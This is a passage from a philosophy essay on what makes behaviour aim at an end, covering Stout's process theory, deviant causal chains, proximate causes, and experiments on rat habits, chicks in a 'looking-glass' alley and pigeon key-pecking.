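Stout offers this solution to his opponents as well. People who think that beliefs and desires come first can require that an action result from a process that characteristically satisfies desires, and the climber's slip doesn't result from such a process. This makes the idea of a process more useful, but the climber's case then doesn't support the rest of Stout's theory, in which facts about means and ends come first.

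The account also excludes some lucky successes. Suppose the woman mixes up two house numbers when she addresses the envelope, but Mr X happens to have moved that morning into the house whose number she wrote. The letter reaches him, as she meant it to. Stout distinguishes between purposeful activity and activity that merely has a purpose behind it. Writing that particular number seems to be the second kind, since the woman didn't write it because it was right.

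### Guidance and responsiveness to reasons

Other philosophers had been moving towards similar views, often because of deviant chains. Stout reports that Christopher Peacocke introduced "differential explanation" in 1979 to make precise the idea that intentional behaviour is characteristically sensitive to certain facts. Such an explanation has to account for differences in what the person does, not just for why they do something. Nerves explain why the climber's hand opened, but the hand wasn't adjusting to what dropping the rope required. Someone who believes in causal chains could accept this sensitivity as an extra condition on the links. Stout thinks it should instead be what identifies the process.

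Myles Brand and Irving Thalberg proposed that the cause of an action must be *proximate* or *sustained*. If there is no gap between the cause and the behaviour, no deviant link can come between them. Stout thinks a process meets this requirement automatically because its results happen while it is still going on, whereas the earlier links in a chain are over by the time the later ones occur.

Harry Frankfurt's view is closer still. In 1978 he argued that whether someone is acting depends on whether they are guiding their movements as they occur. Earlier causes don't settle this, because a cause that has ended can't guide anything. Stout agrees and adds an account of what the guidance consists in. The climber's fingers may open just as they would in a deliberate release, but nothing at that moment is guiding them according to what the climber has in mind.

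John Fischer and Mark Ravizza used a similar idea in 1998 to explain moral responsibility. They require that a person's behaviour result from a "reasons-responsive" mechanism that is the person's own. Stout objects that they bring in mechanisms too late. They seem to assume that we could understand agency without mechanisms and then add them to explain responsibility, whereas he thinks we need them as soon as we treat agency as causal.

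### Whether the account is circular or empty

Stout's analysis of the wind explains drying in terms of a drying mechanism, which sounds like the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". He accepts the comparison. Saying that a patient's falling asleep belonged to the working of opium's dormitive potentiality explains what it means for the opium to have put the patient to sleep. It also explains why the patient fell asleep, since the cause could have been exhaustion instead. It doesn't explain how opium works, and Stout doesn't claim that it does. To be informative, the explanation must also describe the mechanism's characteristic results, as his did for the wind.

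For intentional action, those results are what should happen as a means to a goal, so the worry about circularity now concerns the word "means". The sun's emitting radiation is a way for a stone to become hot, but calling it a means of heating the stone sounds absurd. A means seems to be something an agent could do. Stout admits that his account would fail if this were part of the definition, because he would be explaining agency in terms of means and means in terms of agency.

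Stout avoids this by not requiring at the start that means be possible actions. One version of practical rationality might treat the movements of a robot arm as basic means, and another might treat bolts of lightning that way. The first might correctly describe how some mechanism works, but the second doesn't, because nothing makes lightning strike when a strike would be useful. So the means in a method that explains something turn out to be possible actions. This seems to me a good answer about means, but his use of interference raises a harder problem.

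When a mechanism doesn't produce its characteristic results, Stout may say that something interfered. That explanation could protect almost any claim about what a process aims at. For example, someone might say that a ball in a bowl aims at the bottom by the best available route, and that dents interfere when it gets stuck in them. Stout can answer that an interference must be something one could remove or correct, so that the same mechanism then does what it should. If the dent stays and the ball can reach the bottom only by climbing out, no correction would get the ball to climb by the same mechanism.

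This account works only if we can distinguish improving a mechanism's conditions from replacing the mechanism. Stout says that reprogramming a computer creates a new mechanism, but that when he learns how to wire a plug correctly, his existing mechanism starts working properly again. Both changes alter what happens inside the system and what it will do next time. He treats them differently because people gather the information they need as part of pursuing their goals, while the old program needs a programmer to change it. That is plausible, but it makes the account depend heavily on how a system takes in information.

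### What it takes to belong to a process

The third condition in Stout's definition is that the result belong to the working of the mechanism, though he hasn't fully explained what this means. In his thesis he gives a rough procedure, in which one identifies the mechanism and checks that nothing is interfering with it, then looks for its characteristic events and asks whether any rival process could have produced the event in question. If a stick bursts into flames near a fire and no other fire is around, its burning belongs to that fire. If several fires have merged, there may be no answer as to which one the burning belongs to, and Stout says they have lost their separate identities.

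He suspected that this was too simple. In the 2007 paper he concedes that until somebody does this work, something like a deviant causal chain could reappear. Suppose, for example, that the climber begins to let go deliberately at the same instant that nerves make the hand go slack, and that either would have been enough to drop the rope. Stout discusses a victim whose heart two bullets pierce at once, and says that if we can't separate them, a single conglomerate process killed the victim. Similarly, the rope's fall presumably results from a mixture of intention and nerves. His definition doesn't clearly settle whether the climber dropped it intentionally, and there may be no clear answer.

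The letter example is harder for Stout to accommodate. Mr X may receive the letter when the woman who sent it is asleep, or even dead. If the results of a process happen while it is still going on, it is hard to see how the letter's arrival could belong to a process in her. In the 2007 version of the example, the goal is only to get the letter into the postal system, which happens while she is standing at the box. But people also intentionally get letters to each other. Stout could say that the process extends through the post, though this comes close to making the postal service part of her mechanism again.

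His general defence is that "belonging to a process" is no more mysterious than the idea of one event resulting from another, which every theory of causal chains has to use. This is a fair reply to those theories, but it still leaves the definition less precise than it looks.

### Ann and Tom

Robert Audi describes a case that raises a different difficulty. Tom intends to look at his watch to shorten a conversation. Ann, who likes to think she is making people do what they would have done anyway, presses some buttons, which makes Tom look at his watch exactly when and how he intended to, and he notices nothing.

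Stout says that Tom doesn't look at his watch intentionally, even though his movement is part of how a mechanism that serves a purpose works. The mechanism is Ann's, although Tom's body is part of it. So the case clearly involves agency, and the only question is whose it is. Stout hasn't explained what it is to embody a mechanism, and he calls this a challenge to his approach rather than an objection.

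Fischer and Ravizza face the same challenge, because they require the mechanism to be the agent's own. Stout changes the example to illustrate their view. Ann now wants to make sure Tom looks at his watch, but she will press her levers only if he isn't about to decide to look at it himself. He does decide to, so she does nothing. In a sense Tom couldn't have done otherwise, but he is still responsible, because the process that actually moved him was his own and Ann's readiness to step in didn't change it.

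It is harder to explain why the mechanism isn't Tom's when Ann does press the buttons. If Tom had nerve damage and a small radio implant carried signals from his brain to his arm, most people would say that he looked at his watch intentionally. Yet Ann could pass on his intentions just as faithfully by pressing her buttons. The obvious difference is that Ann has purposes of her own and could decide not to press. But then we have to know who has which purposes before we can tell whose mechanism is at work, and the mechanism was supposed to explain what having a purpose is. This is a serious problem for a theory of agency, but a less serious one for an account of what makes a process aim at an end, since the movement of Tom's arm was clearly for something, no matter whose purpose it served.

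### Whether physics makes the account redundant

When the woman posts her letter, nerves fire and muscles contract. A complete physical explanation of her arm's movement would presumably not mention Mr X's address, so one might conclude that her supposed mechanism plays no part in causing the movement.

Stout replies that several mechanisms can produce the same result without competing. Suppose somebody releases gas in a room, and 20 seconds later a sensor on the far side detects ten molecules. One explanation is diffusion, which depends on pressure, temperature and currents. Another traces how each of the ten molecules travelled from its starting position. Both are real causal explanations. Stout compares the two mechanisms to a plant and its stem. Before a rootless plant flowers, it may occupy exactly the same space as its stem, but they are different things, because the flower will be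 part of the plant and not of the stem. The case of the two bullets is different, since each bullet could have had its effect without the other.

The comparison with gas answers the objection that one event can't have both kinds of cause, but it may make the problem look easier than it is. Physicists can explain why molecules moving at random spread out as the theory of diffusion predicts. But Stout denies that there will be any physical description of how a practical rationality mechanism works, though he still thinks that people are made of neurons and that one could build a purposeful robot out of stainless steel. This leaves unexplained why the firing of neurons so regularly amounts to doing what the end requires.

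There is a better reason to think the physical explanation leaves something out. One physical explanation accounts for why the woman walks to the post box, and a different one would account for why she walks to a friend's house if Mr X had no address. Both walks share the feature of being the way to get the letter to him, but neither physical explanation needs to include this.

### Sehon's non-causal alternative

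One could avoid any competition with physics by denying that teleological explanations are causal. Scott Sehon defends this view in his book *Teleological Realism* (2005). Walden's review of the book, also titled *Teleological Realism*, illustrates the position that Sehon opposes. Telemachus travelled to Sparta because he wanted to find his father, and this "because" seems to be the same kind we use to explain why a dam burst.

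Sehon thinks it isn't. Stoutland's *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* describes Sehon's basic form of explanation as "A φd in order to ψ", where φ stands for an action and ψ for a goal. "Joan went to the kitchen in order to get a glass of wine" gives the state her behaviour was directed towards, not an earlier state that caused it. Two principles govern such explanations. Agents act in ways that are appropriate for achieving their goals, and their goals are of value. Both appropriateness and value are judged relative to the agents' circumstances, what they are in a position to know, and their states of mind. Sehon thinks that cats meet this standard but that wasps, plants and heat-seeking missiles don't.

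Sehon works out which goal an action had by considering what the agent would have done if things had been different. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives essentially the condition that Fulda's cheetah satisfies, since the cheetah would have turned left if the gazelle had. Stout says much the same about the letter. Sehon, however, thinks truths about what the agent would have done rest on the agent's rationality, not on a causal mechanism.

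Stout objects to non-causal views because someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know what made it happen, and a teleological explanation answers that question. He thinks Gilbert Ryle and Alfred Melden, who denied that explanations of action are causal, showed only that such explanations don't describe causal chains. Ryle distinguished between saying that a glass broke because a stone hit it and saying that it broke because it was brittle, and called only the first explanation causal. On Stout's theory of mechanisms, the second can also be causal.

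The philosopher Frederick Stoutland makes a related criticism of Sehon. He accepts that everyday explanations of action are not causal if causal explanation requires strict universal laws, but he sees no need to define causal explanation so narrowly. He also denies that every reason is a goal. For example, he waves at a friend because the friend waved at him, not to achieve anything further. This last point could trouble Stout too, although Stout says only that reasons are "very often" teleological. Stout could add that a person who waves back for no further end will still raise an arm higher to be seen over a parked van.

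The case of Ann and Tom seems to favour a causal view. Looking at his watch is appropriate to Tom's goal, and the goal is of value to him. Ann makes people do what they were going to do anyway, so if shortening the conversation had required a cough, Tom would have intended to cough and Ann would have made him cough. Tom therefore appears to pass Sehon's tests, even though Ann is moving his arm. Sehon might reply that other things are not equal when someone else controls your body, or that the movement isn't Tom's behaviour. But to explain why it isn't his behaviour, Sehon would probably have to mention what is producing it.

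Sehon also has to accept as a brute fact that people reliably act in ways suited to their goals, because he thinks that everyday explanations of action cannot follow from physical science and that nothing else could explain their success. Stoutland thinks there is no mystery here, since such explanations need no support from physics. Stout can at least point to a mechanism in each person that makes the pattern hold, but he denies that physics could describe how it works, so he has not explained why matter arranged in this way should pursue ends.

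## Present causes and the history that built the system

History can explain how matter comes to be arranged so that it pursues ends. Natural selection shaped the lion, and training shaped the dog that fetches a newspaper, so each has some of its features because they were useful in the past. It doesn't follow that whatever the animal does now aims at the same use. For an activity to aim at an end, means-end facts must explain it *proximately*, and facts that only helped to produce the system don't meet this condition.

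### Proximate and ultimate causes

A 1961 paper by the biologist Ernst Mayr made the word "proximate" standard in his field. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains that Mayr's proximate causes are immediate, mechanical influences on a trait, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in a bird's brain. His ultimate causes are historical and explain why an organism has one trait rather than another, often by appeal to natural selection. Mayr's example was bird migration. How birds time their journey and find their way is a different question from what advantage migrating gave their ancestors, so the two answers don't compete.

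Suppose that shortening days make a bird fly south every autumn, and that its ancestors survived because they found food there. One year the southern food runs out, while people in the north put out seed all winter. The bird would do better to stay, but the days shorten as usual and it leaves. Facts about where food used to be help explain why there are birds that leave when the days shorten. But the proximate cause of this bird's departure is the day length, which isn't a fact about how to find food. Every event has proximate causes, even rusting, so the condition is that means-end facts must be among them.

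Laland and colleagues accept that "how" and "why" questions need different answers, but they object to the idea, which biologists often take from Mayr, that an animal's development and learning have no place in an evolutionary explanation. Peahens' preferences help explain why peacocks evolved their tails, and those preferences depend partly on what peahens experience as they grow up. Earthworms change the soil they live in, which affects how natural selection acts on their water-balance organs. Even migration may be less simple than Mayr supposed, since some birds seem to learn about it from other birds.

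Mayr's defenders don't think such cases call for a new account of causes. Before the 2011 paper, Thomas Scott-Phillips and colleagues argued that cultural transmission is a proximate mechanism, so an ultimate explanation of how people speak must still show how speaking that way affects fitness. Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton replied to the paper in 2013 that standard theory already covered causes that run in both directions, and that the theory's critics were relying on Mayr's distinction themselves. The critics haven't given up the distinction entirely. In *More on how and why* (2012), Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues say that it still has explanatory value. In the abstract of a 2013 talk, *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, Laland would keep a distinction between cause and function but drop Mayr's terms, which he finds ambiguous and dated.

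The condition holds whoever is right. Peahens' choices long ago can be part of the history of a peacock's tail, but the tail would be just as long if today's peahens preferred short ones.

### What triggers behaviour and what structured the system

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske drew a related distinction between what *triggers* a piece of behaviour and what *structured* the system so that the trigger has this effect. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to turn on the heater, but an electrician wired the thermostat so that it turns on the heater and not the porch light. Similarly, short days trigger the bird's departure, and natural selection helped structure birds so that short days have this effect.

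A structuring cause can be recent. The electrician may have finished an hour ago, and an animal's own learning can structure what it does later. Dretske argued that learning can give an animal reasons for what it does, because when an animal learns, what a state of its brain indicates about the world can help explain why that state comes to control its movements. He denied that natural selection does the same for an individual, because selection among its ancestors doesn't explain why this individual's inner states have the effects they do.

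### What natural selection explains

Stout cites Dretske for the point that evolution doesn't explain why an individual has its features, and supports it by comparing natural selection to a police identity parade. A witness has described a mugger as about six feet tall, so the police choose only men of that height. This explains why the parade contains tall men, but not why Robert Jones, one of the men in it, grew to six feet, which depends on things like his genes and diet.

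Selection can explain why a population of speckled moths turned black where pollution had darkened the trees. Black moths were harder for predators to see, so more of them survived. But a caterpillar from this population would still grow into a black moth if the trees had since turned white, because its genes produce the colour and don't respond to the trees.

Stout uses the comparison to resist an argument that would turn every evolved function into a purpose. According to this argument, if black colouring is present because it is useful, then the process that made it present happened because that process was useful, and on Stout's theory that is what it is for a process to have a purpose. Stout answers that an individual moth's becoming black is a different process from blackness spreading through the population. Becoming black was useful to the moth, which explains why blackness spread,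 but it did not spread because spreading was useful. He thinks the same is true if selection acts on whole groups, because a group first acquires the feature by luck, and the group's survival then explains why the feature spreads.

Stout's argument doesn't rest on the proximate condition. He objects that the usefulness of one process explains a different process, and this would be true however recent the two processes were. He comes closer to the condition when he adds that a purposive mechanism must be able to act on what is likely to happen, even when this differs from what has been happening. Selection will still favour black moths today even if somebody is going to whitewash the trees next week.

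The philosopher Karen Neander argued that selection does help explain an individual's features. It affects which genes are available for later mutations to build on, and so helps explain how later individuals come to have complex features such as eyes. Even if she is right, this explains features by past causes, and the moth on the whitened tree stays black even though that color no longer hides it.

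Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, holds that Darwin's theory forces us to deny that evolution is goal-directed, but that evolved organisms can be. He also warns against confusing why a behaviour evolved with what makes an animal do it. For example, biologists sometimes write that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha finds this useful for describing why the behaviour evolved, but he thinks the bee doesn't really want anything and is only responding to its hormones.

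What an organism's behaviour aims at can also differ from what the behaviour evolved to do. Freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. Wright thought their goal was to keep the light around them constant, which one can test with artificial lamps, and the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha points out that the advantage was more likely something such as avoiding predators, but he accepts that goal and function can differ. If an experimenter arranged the lamps so that the right brightness was next to a hungry fish, the plankton would presumably swim there, because only the light determines where they swim now, even though predators help explain why they follow it.

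Mayr tried to connect the history to the present. He held that an evolved program guides every goal-directed process and encodes its goal, so the program is already there when the process begins. Okasha doubts that the genome is a program, because what genes do often depends on the environment. He thinks an inner representation of the goal is a more promising candidate. Either could be a present cause, but a program that made a bird leave when the days shorten would also make it leave in the year when there was seed in the north. So whatever history leaves behind must be active now and must also respond to what now serves the end.

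### Designed machines

Stout objects that no repair would make the sitting bird, the pancreas or the rule-based heating system switch to a better means. This objection also has little to do with time. The sugar that makes a pancreas release insulin may have entered the blood only moments ago, so the age of the cause can't be why the pancreas doesn't count as aiming at an end.

The proximate condition gives a separate reason for excluding the pancreas. If a poison stopped insulin from having any effect, a healthy pancreas would still release it whenever blood sugar rose, because it responds to the sugar. The fact that insulin lowers blood sugar helps explain why animals have a pancreas, but it doesn't help produce this release of insulin.

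In the case of the heating system, the condition is closer to Stout's own ground. Suppose someone leaves a window open beside a temperature sensor, so the system overheats the building, and a programmer notices and changes the rules. Stout says that if we count the programmer as part of the mechanism, the whole mechanism follows practical rationality, but only as long as she remains part of it. While she is at her desk, her knowledge of what would keep the rooms comfortable is part of the proximate explanation of what the heating does, but after she leaves, it explains only how the rules came to be there.

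Stout thought that networks that learn from failure weren't enough on their own, because they only react to what has already gone wrong and don't work out in advance what would be best. The same objection seems to apply to any animal that learns from rewards.

### Habits and goal-directed actions in rats

A hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food. Its next press could have two explanations. The rat may press because pressing gets it food that it wants, which psychologists call a *goal-directed action*. Or the earlier food may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses when it sees the lever, no matter what pressing leads to. Psychologists call this a *habit*. As long as the rat still wants the food, an observer can't easily tell the two apart.

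*Outcome devaluation* is one way to tell them apart. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type without requiring a press. In one experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in the other the foods alternated strictly within each session. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, by making them ill after they ate it, and gave the rest an aversion to the other food. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever again without delivering any food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the rest.

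Both groups had fallen ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats couldn't have discovered during the final test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, because pressing led to nothing. If earlier rewards had just built a habit of pressing, both groups should have pressed equally. Apparently the rats that pressed less were combining two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food makes them ill. This is good evidence that what pressing leads to helped control whether they pressed.

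Adams reported in 1982 that this can change with practice. He trained rats to press a lever for pellets, and compared those that had earned 100 with those that had earned 500. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in the rats with less training, but those with more training pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. For the rats with more training, pressing seemed to have become a habit. Long training doesn't always have this effect, and the same rat may press a lever out of habit but still pull a chain for the sake of its reward.

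If a rat presses out of habit, past success explains the pressing, because the rat would never have learned to press if pressing hadn't brought food it liked. But it now presses whether the pellets are delicious or sickening, so whether pressing gets it something it wants makes no difference to what it does. This is true even of a rat that has never fallen ill and enjoys every pellet. That rat's pressing meets Wright's condition if "because" can refer to the rat's past, but what would serve its end now doesn't proximately explain why it presses.

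Dretske's structuring causes don't separate the two kinds of pressing either. Learning from what pressing led to structured the brains of both the rats that earned 100 pellets and those that earned 500. The two groups differ in what inside them produces the pressing during the test.

### Changing what the action leads to

Devaluation changes how much the rat wants the food, but it doesn't change the connection between pressing and getting food. *Contingency degradation* tests this connection, and so bears more directly on means-end facts. One common measure of the connection is

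$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press})$$

Suppose a rat has a 5 per cent chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses and no chance in any second when it doesn't, so that $\Delta P$ is 0.05. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets, so that the chance is also 5 per cent in seconds when the rat doesn't press. The pellets are as good as before and there are more of them, but $\Delta P$ is now zero and pressing no longer improves the rat's chance of getting one. A rat that was pressing in order to get pellets should press less once it has noticed this. In a harsher version, pressing cancels a pellet that would otherwise have come, so $\Delta P$ is negative and a rat that presses out of habit loses food.

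According to Okasha, Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal and to the causal relation between the action and the reward. Dickinson thinks rats meet both requirements. Okasha finds the second requirement too strict, since an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn how its rewards depend on its actions. He may be right about beliefs and desires, but the proximate condition seems to need something like this requirement. If an activity would stay the same whatever it led to, facts about what it leads to can't be among its present causes.

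Contingency degradation can still be misleading. A rat needs some experience of free pellets before it can learn that pressing is useless. If it then slows down over several days, its unrewarded presses may have gradually weakened a habit. But a rat that presses in order to get pellets may also carry on for a while, because it has a lot of evidence that pressing works. Devaluation followed by a test without food avoids gradual relearning, but shows only that the rat is sensitive to the value of the outcome. Passing both tests would be stronger evidence that a rat presses in order to get pellets.

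### The same tests in people

Habits have been harder to produce in people than in rats. Numerous studies had induced them in rats simply by overtraining, but de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to induce them in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report another negative result in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. They also describe the harsher form of the test, in which responding prevents the reward.

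These results have more than one explanation. The participants may have kept acting for the sake of the outcome, perhaps because people in a laboratory pay attention to what they are doing. Or they may have formed habits but suppressed them when something changed. People evidently do form habits, since many have started driving to an old office before remembering that they work somewhere else.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers can also mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation doesn't work well enough. Someone who has just eaten a bag of crisps may still want a few more, and may keep pressing a button to get them. So persistence after devaluation is evidence of a habit only if the person has stopped wanting the outcome.

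### When people accept explanations by function

In everyday life, people often accept past usefulness as an explanation. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey (2006) investigated when they do so. They gave short stories to participants, mostly students, and asked which of several answers to a "why" question they accepted. In one set of stories, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves and prefer those large enough to echo. In one version, Sally knows this and enlarges all the caves to make them echo more. In another, she notices only that large caves are popular and enlarges the rest for that reason. In the last, she enlarges them by accident while making them safer. The students then said whether Sally's caves are large "because larger caves produce audible echoes".

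Each of the 36 students in this experiment read one story of each kind, with different objects in each. They accepted the explanation by function 86 per cent of the time when the maker intended the effect, 50 per cent when the maker was only following popularity, and 17 per cent when the change was an accident. The results did not differ significantly between stories about artefacts, parts of animals and natural objects like caves.

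Half the students might have misunderstood the story, which would explain the 50 per cent, so a second experiment tested this with 32 students. In one story, Fred, a genetic engineer, gives all his weed-eating gophers pointy claws because his customers prefer them. He doesn't realise that they prefer them because the claws damage weed roots. Across the stories, the students agreed 81 per cent of the time that the maker probably wouldn't have made the change if it had lacked the useful effect, but they accepted that effect as an explanation only 53 per cent of the time. Many of them therefore understood what the effect had caused and still rejected it as an explanation.

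Lombrozo and Carey next tested whether people need there to have been an intention before they accept an explanation by function. They told 36 students about animals such as a lemur whose large eyes help it to catch bugs. When people had bred the animals for the feature, 78 per cent accepted the explanation, compared with 94 per cent when natural selection was responsible. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the results don't suggest that an intention is necessary.

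People might also want the process to be part of a general pattern. In the fourth experiment, 58 per cent of the 36 people who read one story about a maker who follows popularity accepted the explanation, compared with 81 per cent of another 36 who read two similar stories first. When a further 18 people read three stories about accidents, only 3 accepted the explanation, so repeatedly mentioning a useful effect wasn't enough. In the last experiment, 36 students judged an explanation and then rated the plausibility of a similar story. Those who had accepted the explanation gave an average rating of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.50 for those who had rejected it. This result is weaker than the others because it is a correlation and was significant only on a one-tailed test.

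Lombrozo and Carey conclude that adults accept an explanation of something by its function when that function helped bring it about through a process that fits a predictable pattern. They suggest that explanations serve to pick out information people can use to predict new cases and intervene in them.

Neither requirement is about what is happening now. Nearly everyone accepted that lemurs have large eyes because large eyes are better for catching bugs, even though the lemur's eyes would stay large if the bugs started to glow in the dark. So an explanation like this sounding natural is no evidence that anything is currently aiming at the useful result. Sally's case shows that a present cause isn't sufficient for aiming either. When she follows popularity, the echo in large caves helps explain why she is enlarging them now, through its effect on the tourists, but she is aiming at popular caves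 rather than echoing ones.

### How recent a cause must be

The condition needs a narrower sense of "proximate" than the one biologists use. According to Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?*, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen proposed asking about the mechanism, development, function and evolutionary history of every biological phenomenon, and both mechanism and development count as proximate. By this standard, a rat's training is a proximate cause of its pressing whether it presses out of habit or to get pellets.

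Whether a process aims at an end depends less on how long ago its cause occurred than on whether what remains of that cause lets the activity change when the person learns that something else would serve the end. A time limit on causes therefore won't draw the distinction. Suppose a girl reads that there is water under a certain palm tree, and digs there forty years later when she is thirsty. What she learned still guides her digging, and she would stop if a passer-by convinced her that the water had dried up. By contrast, when a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks a fraction of a second later, and it would kick whether or not kicking was any use.

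Habits are harder to classify because they can fade. A rat that presses out of habit will probably stop eventually if pressing never brings food again, so its pressing follows what works over a few weeks, though not from minute to minute. One could therefore say that the longer process of learning and unlearning is for the sake of food, even if the individual presses aren't. But selection also follows what works over a long enough time, and the moths would presumably turn pale again after enough generations on white trees. If this doesn't make evolution goal-directed, then slow fading doesn't make a habit goal-directed either. The rats in the 1981 experiments are a stronger case for goal-directedness, because after a food had made them ill, they pressed less for it even before any press had brought them that food again.

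## Dependence that works against the end

A present cause can make an activity work against the end. Suppose the rats that fell ill had then pressed the lever more for the food that sickened them than for the other food. The outcome of pressing would still have been among the present causes of their pressing, so the proximate condition would not exclude this case. A second condition has to exclude dependence that makes the end less likely.

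### Richard's favours

Richard is a human case of this. His belief that his subordinate is wealthy drives him to do her useless favours. Butterfill says that if Richard had thought that wealthy people respond well to favouritism, her wealth might have been a reason for him to favour her. He might then have done the same things because of the same belief about her wealth, but the two cases would differ in how her wealth bears on what he wants.

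Butterfill, drawing on the philosopher David Velleman, wants to show that acting on a belief doesn't make what one believes a reason for the act. He isn't proposing a test for aiming. Someone might reply, as with deviant causal chains, that the belief has to cause the act in the right way. Butterfill answers that saying which way is right already amounts to saying what makes something a person's reason. He finds it quite plausible that Richard acts for no reason.

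Yet Butterfill also describes Richard as doing the favours *in order to* win her good opinion. If that is correct, Richard has an end, and the second condition should not imply otherwise. It won't if it applies to each way his conduct depends on the facts, rather than to Richard as a whole. The dependence on her wealth defeats his purpose, so it can't be what makes the favours aim at her good opinion. Something else might, such as his choosing favours that she is likely to notice and stopping once she has left the company. If nothing like this is true of him, and the thought of her money simply triggers the favours, it is hard to see what "in order to" adds.

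### Left or right

An invented example puts numbers on the direction of dependence. An animal comes to a fork, and food lies to the left or the right with equal chance. Let $s$ be the animal's chance of going left when the food is on the left, minus its chance of going left when the food is on the right:

$$s = P(\text{goes left} \mid \text{food left}) - P(\text{goes left} \mid \text{food right})$$

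The animal succeeds if it goes left when the food is on the left, or right when the food is on the right. Each situation comes up half the time, so

$$P(\text{success}) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{goes left} \mid \text{food left}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 - P(\text{goes left} \mid \text{food right})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2}$$

Here are three animals that behave differently at the fork.

| Animal | Goes left when food is left | Goes left when food is right | $s$ | Finds food | Information about the food |
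|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Contrary mover | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Always goes left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 bits |

The last column shows how many bits of information an observer gains about the food's location by seeing which way the animal turns. One bit would identify the correct side with certainty. An observer can be 90 per cent sure that the food is on the side the follower chooses, or 90 per cent sure that it is on the side opposite the contrary mover's choice. In both cases about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the observer has gained about 0.53 bits. An observer who knew the contrary mover's habits could therefore find the food as reliably by watching it as by watching the follower.

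The *amount* of dependence therefore can't distinguish an animal that aims at food from one that does the opposite. The sign of $s$ can, at least in this example. A positive sign is not enough for aiming, since a ball in a smooth bowl also goes left when the bottom is on its left. A value of zero isn't enough either. The animal that always goes left never works against its chances of eating, but the food's location doesn't affect what it does.

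### Chicks that had to walk away from their food

An experimenter can turn a follower into a contrary mover by changing its surroundings, as Hershberger (1986) did with young chicks in *An approach through the looking-glass*. He was testing a theory which predicts that an animal can't get what it is after if its movements have the reverse of their usual effect on what it sees. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a long, straight alley with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The title compares the chicks to Lewis Carroll's Alice, who has to walk the other way to approach things.

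For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. A step towards the cup widened the gap by one step and a step away narrowed it by one step, so these chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it. For the other 20, the cup moved in the same direction but only half as far as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it but had to walk twice the distance. In half of each group only the cup moved, and in the other half everything the chick could see moved with it.

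Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. The chick started 7.6 centimetres from the cup and moved on to longer distances after four successes in a row. When the chicks had to walk away from the food, they reached it on 35 per cent of trials if only the cup moved and 22 per cent if their surroundings moved too. The figures for the chicks that could walk towards it were 99 and 94 per cent. Five of the ten chicks in the hardest group never managed four successes in a row, even from the nearest starting point. The more active ones chased the cup to the end of the alley, so they weren't short of effort.

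Hershberger then turned the motor off and gave every chick ten more trials with the cup standing still. All four groups now succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials. This makes it very hard to believe that the chicks had been trying to keep the food away. They approached the cup much as before, and only the result of approaching it had changed.

Hershberger was testing William Powers's theory that animals act by controlling what they perceive. On this theory, a chick chooses something to approach, which means making it look larger, and its legs then move to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In the looking-glass alley, this correction increased the difference, so the chick ran faster and fell further behind. It couldn't choose different leg movements to reach what it had chosen to approach.

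If that is right, the chicks had an end but pursued it rigidly, which counts against the view that, in approaching the cup, they were doing whatever would get them food. By the tenth day they had plenty of evidence that running at the cup drove it away, and some had used that evidence for a while. When only the cup moved, the chicks first learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked the spot where they would meet the cup. Then they got worse again because they began turning towards the cup too soon. Hershberger describes them wandering off and pecking at the wall with apparent unconcern, then turning round to lunge at the cup, which shot away.

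Chick No. 3 did much better, although everything it could see was moving. It stood sideways in the alley with its head up, ignored the cup, and sidestepped until the tape above the cup was directly in front of it. Then it put its head down and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. When it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away as the others did, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. This is the experiment's best evidence of a chick aiming at food in the demanding sense, since it found another means when the usual one failed, but no other chick in the group did so well.

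### Pigeons whose pecks cancelled their food

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit up a key, a small disc that a pigeon can peck, just before delivering grain. The grain came whether or not the bird pecked. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between the 20th and 40th trials. Psychologists call this *Pavlovian* learning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal because something important follows it, whereas in *instrumental* learning the animal responds because of what its own action leads to.

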